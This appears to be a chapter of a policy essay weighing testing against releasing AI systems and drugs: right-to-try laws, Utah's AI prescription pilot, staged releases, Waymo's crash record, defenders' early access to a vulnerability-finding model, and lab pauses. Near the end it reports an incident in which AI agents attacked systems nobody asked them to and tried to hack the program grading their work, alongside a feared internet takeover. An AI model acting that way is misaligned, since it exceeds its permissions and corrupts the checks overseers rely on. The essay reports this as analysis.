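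States have since widened the right. Eighteen now have laws covering individualised treatments, which doctors tailor to one patient, according to Deseret News (2026), and members of Congress have proposed a federal version. Lopez (2026), in *Statement on the Right to Try for Individualized Treatments*, argued for such a law in Kentucky by telling the story of Keira Riley, a girl with a rare disease that destroys the brain. By the time doctors found the same disease in her older sister, it was too late to treat. The story explains why families want these laws, but we can't tell from one patient how often the treatments work.

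Montana's law is the broadest, because a patient needn't be dying or even ill. Center for Genetics and Society's *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* says that access is in theory open to anyone who consents and can pay, including people who hope to live longer. The first drug won approval under it by September 2026, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026), so it is too early to know how patients will fare.

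State laws can also have odd results. *Why you can't use your right to try*, a supporter's complaint, points out that patients in Utah can legally get some stem cell treatments that have not been tested in trials, but not those that a Salt Lake City company has taken into late-stage trials.

### Consent when nobody knows the odds

Right-to-try laws began with dying patients, and a little arithmetic shows why their case is the strongest. Suppose a woman expects to live six months. An experimental drug has a chance r of adding 20 years to her life and a chance q of killing her at once. It raises her life expectancy if

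20 × r > 0.5 × q,

which means if r is more than a fortieth of q. Even if the drug were as likely as not to kill her, a 1.25% chance of the 20 years would be enough. She can make a sensible choice with only a vague idea of either number.

Now suppose she has a manageable disease and expects to live another 20 years, and the drug might add five. The condition becomes 5 × r > 20 × q, so r must be more than four times q. If there is a 1% chance that the drug will kill her, she needs more than a 4% chance of the benefit. To know whether the drug meets this condition, she needs good estimates of both probabilities, and these have to come from testing.

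This is a reason to be wary of extending the right to healthier people. The 2018 Act requires patients to have a "life-threatening" disease, a term that can include diabetes and heart disease, which patients may live with for decades. An experimental drug can make even a dying patient's last months worse, and under Montana's law, dying patients may lose hospice care and have to pay for everything themselves.

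Informed consent depends on information that someone has to collect. In Flanigan's example of the six dying patients, Mark can tell them the odds, but a developer who has not examined an AI system may only be able to tell patients that the odds are unknown.

Patients can still understand and accept the answer "nobody knows", and it will be more informative if the developer adds what happened with similar products. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) requires "a realistic description of the most likely outcome". For a cancer drug that has just passed Phase 1, that would usually be no benefit, because so few such drugs succeed. The same bill seems to have dropped an older requirement to warn patients about unanticipated symptoms, which is a strange omission from a consent form for a drug that so few people have taken.

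The developer should also explain why the risks are unknown. Flanigan says that someone who joins a mountain-biking tour accepts the dangers of the trail, but not those of equipment that the company failed to maintain. By the same reasoning, a patient accepts the risks that remain after a reasonable investigation. If a developer could have found a fault by spending three days with old hospital records, its ignorance is culpable even if the consent form discloses it.

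A patient might knowingly accept an AI system even if its developer skipped a test. If she has four weeks to live and the developer tells her the test would take eight, she has a good reason not to wait. A patient who expects to live another 20 years doesn't have that reason, and should ask why the developer can't finish the test first.

Flanigan would punish sellers who hide known risks. On its own, this rule discourages testing, since a company that never tests has no known risks to disclose. She responds that officials could certify the products that pass their tests and let people buy the others at their own risk. Buyers would then have a reason to prefer tested products, and companies would have a reason to test. This could work well for people who can wait for a certificate, but it gives less protection to desperate people, who may take whatever is available.

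### A drug, a chatbot and a waiting room

How far consent can justify using AI that has not been fully tested depends on four questions. The table shows how they apply to a dying patient offered an AI-designed drug, a person without a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, and a hospital that runs a triage tool on everyone who arrives.

| | AI-designed drug | Chatbot for diagnosis | Triage tool |
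|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient know that AI is involved? | Yes, if the doctor mentions it | Yes | Usually not |
| Can anyone state the risk? | Roughly, from trials of the drug | Only if the developer has tested it with ordinary users | Only after tests on similar patients |
| Is there an alternative? | None that works well | Waiting, a pharmacist or a web search | Yes, nurses can sort patients without it |
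| Does the harm stay with the patient? | Mostly | Mostly | No |

Rentosertib, the lung drug described earlier, is the easiest case because researchers are testing it as they would any other drug. A patient too ill to join the trial needs to know how the drug affected people who took it, and how a computer found it hardly matters. The design method would matter more if AI designed a treatment for a single patient, as the newer state laws might allow. Nobody would have taken that treatment before, so the best evidence would be how earlier patients had done with other treatments designed the same way.

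Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain knows that it is AI and may have nobody else to ask, but she probably doesn't know how well people like her do with it. The trial by Bean and colleagues showed that they can do far worse than the chatbot does alone. A company that advertised only the chatbot's own score would mislead her, even if the score was accurate. She needs the score for ordinary users. A developer can measure that quickly, so telling her that nobody knows would be a poor excuse.

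Most of the harm from a wrong answer falls on the person who asked. Exceptions include a parent asking about a sick child and a user who takes leftover antibiotics. Flanigan herself accepts limits on self-medication where misusing antibiotics would breed resistant infections, because other people would catch them.

The triage tool is the hardest to justify by patient consent. Some patients arrive unconscious, and others are too frightened or in too much pain to read a form. Opting out wouldn't protect them either. If a woman asks a nurse to rank her by hand, the tool still determines which of the other patients go ahead of her, so she waits longer if it wrongly moves one of them up the queue. The hospital therefore has to justify the tool to all its patients on other grounds, for example with evidence that it lowers the risk for heart patients, stroke patients and everyone else it sorts.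 Launching a superintelligence would also put people at risk whether or not they agree, but the hospital can at least measure the triage tool's risk first.

### When early access slows a trial

Letting some patients take an experimental drug outside a trial spares them the wait for approval, but it can lengthen the wait for others by slowing recruitment. In an invented example, a trial needs 200 patients and recruits 20 a month, so it fills up in ten months. If a quarter of the likely volunteers get the drug elsewhere, recruitment falls to 15 a month and takes more than 13 months. If the drug works and would save 30 lives a month once approved, the delay leads to about 100 deaths among later patients.

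In the Abigail Alliance case, the FDA raised the worry that trials would be harder to fill if patients could get experimental drugs outside them. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Flanigan quotes, replied that if a trial needs 200 patients and 10,000 want the drug, there is little reason to deny it to all 10,000. During the AIDS epidemic, people who didn't qualify for a trial could get some experimental drugs on a parallel track. The Right to Try Act likewise covers only patients who can't join a trial. Montana's law has no such condition, and Goodwin's *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments?* (2026) asks whether the law will make trials harder to fill.

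Flanigan goes further and suggests that if patients would join a trial only because they can't get the drug otherwise, the trial may be unethical. Researchers may randomly assign patients only while unsure which treatment is better, and these patients evidently believe the drug is better. But patients can be confident and still be wrong, as doctors were about flecainide.

She has a better argument in the Women's Health Initiative, which tested hormone therapy after menopause. Tens of thousands of women joined even though doctors already prescribed the hormones widely, partly because they seemed to prevent heart attacks. So trials can recruit people when a treatment is already available outside the trial. The trial also found that the hormones raised the risk of a heart attack, which years of ordinary use had not revealed.

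AI developers can record far more about ordinary use than drug companies can, but without a comparison group of people who don't use the system, their records could mislead them in the same way. Such a group also becomes harder to find as more people use the system.

### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. The system covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A patient goes to a website, proves who she is and answers questions about her health. The system looks up her prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either sends a renewal to a pharmacy or passes her to a doctor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The system may not start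 a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

Most of the conditions for consent seem to be met here. Patients choose to use the website and know that it is AI, many could ask a doctor instead, and a bad renewal mainly hurts the person who requested it. The risk is harder to state. Before the launch, Doctronic published a study in which its system matched clinicians' diagnoses in four out of five urgent-care cases and their treatment plans in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But diagnosing a new illness is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking an old drug.

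The first five months of the pilot give more relevant evidence. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so they disagreed with the system in six or seven of every 100 requests. The system may be unreliable, or doctors may often disagree with each other about renewals. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a second doctor's opinion on the same cases. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

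Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state's AI office replied that a physician still reviews every recommendation in the first phase, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That addresses the concern about patients in this phase, but it doesn't show that the system will be safe without physicians. The physicians are due to check the first 250 patients. Even if they find no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the 3/n rule from the section on medical AI. Patients who use the system afterwards can give informed consent only if someone tells them the risk could be that high.

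The state has also considered whether the system should have to see patients' health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of having the records against how much information prescribers usually have when they renew a drug. Ordinary practice is a fair comparison for judging the harm of delay, but it is a weaker standard for judging whether someone has investigated enough, as the case of the New Zealand doctor who prescribed penicillin without reading the notes shows. If the system could check a record in seconds, a failure to check is harder to excuse than it would be for a busy doctor.

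### Licensing AI like a doctor

Patients rarely know how often their own doctor makes mistakes. They rely on a licence as evidence that somebody competent has checked the doctor. Trang (2025) reports in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* that four health policy experts have proposed licensing AI in a similar way. A developer would get a licence for its base model, with a defined scope of practice. The model would have to reach minimum scores and then work under supervision in an accredited clinic. Afterwards, it might be retested regularly, and a board might hear complaints about it.

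A licence would suit a chatbot, whose uses are too varied for a drug-style trial. It would also make consent easier, since users could rely on the licence instead of judging the technical evidence themselves. But a medical licence works partly because a doctor who qualified last year is the same person today and treats a limited number of patients. An AI model may change within months, and one fault can affect everyone who uses it. A licence for AI would therefore have to cover a particular version and lapse when the developer makes a substantial change, so that patients do not rely on an examination that a different system passed.

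## Releasing in stages while testing continues

The triage company could let one hospital in ten use its tool during the eight-week test, instead of keeping it from every hospital until the test ends or selling it to all of them today. Suppose again that a fault would kill 40 people a week at full use. Over the eight weeks, the pilot would save about 7 lives on average (90% of 8) and lose about 3 (10% of 32). If the tool were faulty, 32 people would die before the test found the fault, but the other hospitals would never have used it.

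By the same arithmetic, the company would do even better by releasing the tool everywhere and running the test at the same time. Over the eight weeks, that would save 72 lives on average and lose 32. But this assumes that the test is certain to find the fault and that every hospital stops using the tool that day. If hospitals took more than ten further weeks to stop, testing first would have been better. Testing first is also better, however quickly hospitals react, if one death caused by releasing the tool counts for more than 2.25 deaths caused by waiting.

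### What each stage can reveal

A staged release gives a system to a limited group first and widens access as evidence comes in. The table lists the main forms, along with silent running, which often comes before them.

| Form | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside clinicians | Whether the system is accurate on a hospital's own patients | How staff react to it, and whether patients do better |
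| Trial sites | Effects on staff and patients, if similar sites without the system serve as a comparison | Rare faults, and problems at hospitals unlike the trial sites |
| Selected users | Problems that come up in real work | How less skilled users will do, and how other people might misuse it |
| Conditional approval | Long-term effects, if someone finishes the required study | Almost everything, if nobody does |
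| Full release with monitoring | Rare faults, and effects that take months of use to develop | Harm that looks like ordinary illness, unless some patients go without the system |

Silent running, in which nobody sees the tool's advice, is the safest stage, but patients get no benefit from it, so for them it is the same as a delay.

A small stage limits the harm from a fault, but it can also make the fault harder to notice. The triage tool's fault kills one patient in 5,000. If one hospital in ten uses the tool for eight weeks, it will sort about 160,000 patients, and the fault will kill about 32 of them. Suppose another 1,600, or 1%, would die anyway. Chance alone would move that number up or down by 40 or more about a third of the time, so nobody would notice the 32 extra deaths. At full release over the same eight weeks, there would be 320 extra deaths on top of 16,000, which is enough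 to stand out from chance.

The company can get the same clarity from the pilot if it knows which patients to examine. If heart patients account for a tenth of the deaths, 32 extra deaths among an expected 160 stand out as clearly as 320 among 16,000. A developer should therefore decide before the pilot which groups of patients it will examine separately.

### RAND's case for learning on the road

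Some systems improve mainly through use, so holding them back also delays the improvements. The best-known version of this argument is about self-driving cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the research organisation RAND, describes a model that staff members Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used to compare two policies.

Kalra and Groves compared two policies for releasing self-driving cars. Under the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They improve as they cover more miles and are about 90% safer by 2035. After 40 years they account for 80% of all miles driven in the United States. Under the second policy, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years. By 2070 the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Kalra and Groves tried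 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in most it also saved more in the near term.

Most of the gap arises because drivers start switching 20 years sooner. Faster learning explains only part of it, since the early cars become nearly perfect just five years before the late ones go on sale. On a rough calculation that assumes steady uptake, the early cars save only about a seventh of the 1.1 million lives before 2040. They save the rest later, when they are very safe and already common.

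The study also assumes that the first cars really are 10% safer than human drivers. Its two policies vary how safe a car has to be and leave the thoroughness of checking the same. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. The result is therefore a good argument against requiring cars to be nearly perfect, but it doesn't support releasing a car before finding out whether it is safer than a human driver.

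Learning on real roads also has to be faster than learning in simulators or on test tracks, and the public has to tolerate some crashes. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a fairly safe car "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right standard probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband ran a self-driving vehicle company at the time. RAND says this had no influence on the report.)

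### Waymo's record

Nearly a decade later, there is real evidence about how driverless cars perform. Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024. Its driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had been in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes that caused any injury were 82% less frequent.

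Waymo bases the human figure on police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injuries of any severity, it also adjusts for the roughly one in three injury crashes that people never report. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo staff, describes this approach.

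The comparison has limits. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. That average is the right one if a Waymo ride replaces a typical car journey, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. Waymo has also driven too few miles to compare deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

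In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed accounts of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, based on a small sample.

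This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the roads they use. It doesn't test RAND's claim that cars only 10% safer should go on sale, because Waymo's cars are much safer than that and the company introduced them city by city. It also doesn't show how much the cars learned from public roads, since Waymo's headline figures combine every version of its software since the service began.

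Kalra's worry about a backlash has proved right. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. A single crash was enough to shut down each company's programme.

Even for self-driving cars, monitoring depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. They must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues add that people can't keep reading crash reports by hand as the number of cars grows.

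### Early access for defenders

The first users of a system can make its later release safer for everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it to organisations that could repair those flaws before attackers had a model as capable, and did not release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and says more than 40 other organisations received access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

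Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Nobody knows how many of the 271 would have led to an attack. But Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of them, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Attackers could therefore, in principle, have found them too.

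Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". That is more plausible for a browser that updates itself than for software that busy hospitals or factories have to update by hand. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that 99% of the flaws the model had found still needed attention when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. By June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and repairing them.

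Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but estimated that hundreds of thousands would eventually need such tools. In October it moved to three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Defenders without early access still benefit when a supplier repairs software they use, but they can't use the tools to check software they wrote themselves.

### How long a head start should last

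*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of early access as a game. An AI company decides how many weeks before everyone else defenders will get a new model. An attacker and a defender then race each other over the same software flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on which model it has.

Even with the same model, the defender has more to do than the attacker. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Users then take about nine weeks to install the patch, and the attacker can study it to work out what the flaw was.

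A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. The next table shows how long each side needs for a single flaw, calculated from the paper's success rates and excluding attacks based on finished repairs.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker can exploit the flaw | Defender sends out a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use the previous model) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
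| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it lengthens the attackers' lead from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only defenders get the model, they move ahead.

In the full model, the company's best early-access window is the one with the greatest benefit to defenders after subtracting the cost of delay. In the main example, which has two flaws, that window is 24 weeks, and attacks are about a fifth less frequent than with immediate public release. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates, some period of early access was best in 80 to 95% of cases, depending on which models they compared.

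However, the length of the window depends on the loss caused by delay, which nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. They set the loss from each week's delay at a twentieth of the damage that attackers could do in a week with one unrepaired flaw. On that scale, a 24-week window benefits defenders by 3.48 units, while the delay causes a loss of 1.2. If the loss from delay were three times as large, the same window would do slightly more harm than good. Landolt and colleagues say they identify a strategy, not a precise duration.

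The success rates are also uncertain. They come from an AI model, GPT-5.1, playing five different security experts, whose errors may well be similar. The finding that early access is best in 80 to 95% of cases therefore reflects how much those five experts' estimates differed, and the real uncertainty may be greater.

The model includes only the company's own cost of delay. The opportunity cost also includes what ordinary users lose while they wait for an AI that could help them with medicine or anything else, and counting that loss would shorten the best window. But a company that cares more about lost sales than about the damage from attacks will choose too short a window.

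Competition also limits the window, though the model leaves it out. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A 168-day window starting with the April announcement would have ended on 22 September, before the six-month mark. A one-year window might have lasted longer than the advantage it was meant to protect.

### Monitoring medical AI after release

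The FDA can order a company to collect data on a medical device after it goes on sale, but the agency says its authority is limited and it lacks the staff to issue many more of these orders. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), published by the Paragon Health Institute, proposes that hospitals and manufacturers do most of the monitoring and concentrate on AI devices that may give different answers to the same input and could seriously harm patients.

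Under the proposal, hospitals would periodically rerun the manufacturer's approval test on devices that change as they take in new data, and would do so less often if the results stayed stable. They would use their records systems to track errors and patient outcomes for devices whose answers vary because of how they are built. Hospitals with the same device would pool anonymous summaries in a shared registry, which would alert the FDA and the manufacturer to problems.

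This would be much cheaper than monitoring every device equally. The registry could also reveal a tool that works in one hospital and fails in another, as Epic's first sepsis model did. But both checks could miss a fault like the triage tool's. A tool that always ranks heart patients too low is consistent, so it might not qualify for monitoring. Rerunning the manufacturer's test wouldn't help if that test missed the fault the first time, although Coleman and Pencina would let hospitals add their own data.

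Taking part would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina argue that manufacturers would join because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Some would, but a manufacturer that suspects a fault may prefer not to collect evidence of it.

### When staging can replace earlier testing

A developer can reasonably leave a question to a staged release under five conditions:

- Somebody could detect the harm. A car crash is obvious, while a death in a waiting room may look like heart disease.
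- Stopping the system would stop the harm, as it would with the triage tool.
- The first stage is small enough to limit the harm if things go wrong.
- Somebody has a duty to look, with a deadline and the money to do it.
- Somebody can withdraw the system, and would do so even if customers objected.

If one of these conditions fails for some kinds of harm, the developer may need to test in advance only for those. The triage company could do the one-week check of heart patients' old records first, and look for slow screens and confusing alerts during the pilot.

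Companies often neglect their duty to investigate a product once it is on sale. Some drug companies have taken years to complete the follow-up trials they promised in return for early approval. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that such a trial be under way before it approves the drug. An AI developer could make a similar commitment by having each stage of a release end automatically on a fixed date unless the results justify continuing. Hospitals would then have a reason to ask for the study, because they would lose the tool if nobody did it.

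An expiry date may not work once users depend on the system, as hospitals came to depend on Epic's original sepsis model. Staff may also lose the skills they need to work without a tool, as the study of colonoscopy suggested. Hospitals in a pilot can guard against this by having staff sort patients without the tool on some shifts. If the hospital chooses those shifts at random, they also provide a comparison group.

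When a developer publishes a model's weights, releasing in stages protects people only from the versions it hasn't yet released. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version. If the smaller versions had caused serious harm, OpenAI could only have held back the larger ones. A developer that plans to publish weights can still learn from a staged release if it first runs the model on its own servers, where it can cut off access. It has to finish any test that might lead it to withdraw the model before it publishes the weights.

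## Who does the weighing and how to check it

Whoever decides whether a system moves to the next stage usually has something to gain or lose. An official who approves a harmful product may lose their career, while a company earns nothing from a product it holds back. Either incentive can distort an estimate without anyone lying.

### How blame slows regulators

Tabarrok argued that the FDA is cautious because the press reports on the victims of bad drugs but not on people harmed by delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, adds that nobody can sue FDA reviewers for negligence, but Congress and the newspapers can humiliate them.

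The essay's best evidence comes from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller's account is direct evidence of the motive, although it is his memory of a single conversation. It is weaker evidence of harm to patients, because the FDA approved the insulin about five months after the company applied.

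The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a rival account in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA's power rests on its reputation with several audiences, including scientists, doctors, companies, patients and Congress. The agency can damage that reputation by being slow as well as careless. In an earlier study of 450 drugs, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthy patient organisations or a lot of press coverage.

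That is hard to reconcile with the idea that victims of delay have no influence. The critics partly concede this in their essay when they name AIDS patients as a rare exception. An agency that feared only the mistake of approving a harmful drug would also have been unlikely to approve Posicor and Duract over its own reviewers' warnings.

On both accounts, a visible disaster does a regulator great damage. But on Carpenter's account, the people who wait too long are mainly those who have no one to speak for them. Most patients who might benefit from the triage tool have no one, since they have never heard of it. The company selling the tool will probably end up speaking for them.

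### Why developers may count generously

A company that speaks on behalf of waiting patients also chooses which evidence to show. Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model were much better than what the Michigan researchers found. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes an admission by Anthropic's chief executive about the company's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

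The weight k from the earlier section is the number of deaths from waiting that count as much as one death from releasing. We can use it to estimate roughly how far incentives can move a decision. Suppose people are five times as likely to blame an official for a death from a faulty triage tool as for a death from waiting. An official who cared only about blame would act as if k were 5 and accept up to 111 weeks of testing.

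Suppose the company collects half the value of the tool's benefits as revenue, and has to pay full compensation for only a tenth of the deaths from a fault, because most families never discover the cause. If it cared only about money, it would act as if k were 0.2 and accept a delay of little more than 4 weeks. Someone who counted all deaths equally would accept 22 weeks. The official would therefore insist on the eight-week test and the company would refuse it, even if they agreed about every fact.

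David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued in September that product liability lawsuits should correct this by disciplining AI companies, and that governments should not set up an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Strict European liability rules are due to start on 9 December 2026.

Liability would help, but it is hard to set at the right level. If the triage company had to pay for every death from a fault while still collecting only half the benefit, it would act as if k were 2 and might test for 44 weeks. If most families couldn't trace the deaths to the fault, it would test too little. Liability would also do nothing about a catastrophe that left nobody to sue. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that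 liability is vital but not enough.

### How long frontier developers test and wait

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. A GPT-4 tester said testers had six months before that model's release in 2023. Some testers of a later model, o3, were getting less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

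A shorter test is an improvement if it catches as many faults. But testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, and a test lasting a few days seems unlikely to find such problems unless the testers already know what to look for.

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that this framework is a licensing system in practice. Early access need not delay release by the full 30 days, because officials can test a finished model while the developer runs its own last checks.

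Other recent delays hold back different things, and different people wait as a result.

| Delay | What it holds back | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Government access up to 30 days before release | Public release, if the developer would otherwise have been ready sooner | Users |
| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI's researchers, then users of later models |
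| Anthropic's pause in general release | Public release of new frontier models | Users |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model to improve future models | Anthropic's researchers, then users of later models |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | The start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model | Anthropic's researchers, then users of that model |

OpenAI stopped work for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Holding back a product would not have dealt with that problem, which arose inside the company. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest in-house models are now too dangerous to release. Keeping those models from the public reduces misuse by customers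 but does little about what the models might do while staff use them.

Delaying a model's internal use need not delay its release to customers. Under the 14-day rule alone, Anthropic could sell a new model to hospitals on the first day. Patients would lose only if the rule delayed later models, so a company that objects to such a rule on patients' behalf has to base its argument on those later models.

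### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order required the company to keep them from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day through Anthropic's own platforms.

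Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what users lost in those 19 days. The loss was probably much less than the full value of the models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use only on 9 June, so few people could have come to depend on it, and users could go back to earlier Claude models or use a competitor's. Medical research probably lost little, because Fable 5 was then refusing most basic questions about biology. Security teams may have lost more if they were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software.

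The withdrawal was a good chance to measure the value of a frontier model, because everyone lost access on the same day for a reason unrelated to how well their work was going. A software company or a hospital group could have compared its results during the gap with its results in the weeks after 1 July, and with those of similar organisations that never used Fable 5. Such a study might have found no difference, which would have been useful to know before anyone claimed that a three-week delay to a model of this kind causes deaths.

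Judging the order itself would also require evidence of what harm it prevented. Some of the loss was avoidable in any case. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built a way to check nationality and kept access open for most American users.

### What Amodei would do with more time

People have proposed slowing AI since at least 2023. At the time, Amodei thought this made little sense because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about those dangers seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

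By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

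His answer to his own question is now that current models are good enough to study, and he believes an extra year or two spent making them safe could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's reason for pausing late, which is that safety work achieves more per month at that stage.

Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside companies, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader control of the pace of development. The limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the waiting period.

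Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure from competition and investors. This is an interpretation, but a believable one, since the company had gone public that month.

Anthropic also put off pretraining its next models from November to January, and paused general release until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving these employees is good evidence that the company is using the time, because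 it gives up the work they would otherwise have done. The 18,000 fixes are harder to judge without knowing how many of the issues were serious.

### How much time the waits would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waiting period in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because every new generation of AI models has to wait, but shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers meanwhile carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

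The shorter of the two periods Amodei hoped for was a year, and a 60-day wait would gain about a third of that. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining the whole year would take a wait of nearly six months after each model.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, gives similar figures. He estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would push back the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and 14-day waits by about four weeks. Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. Since both analyses rely on the same group's model, their agreement adds little confidence.

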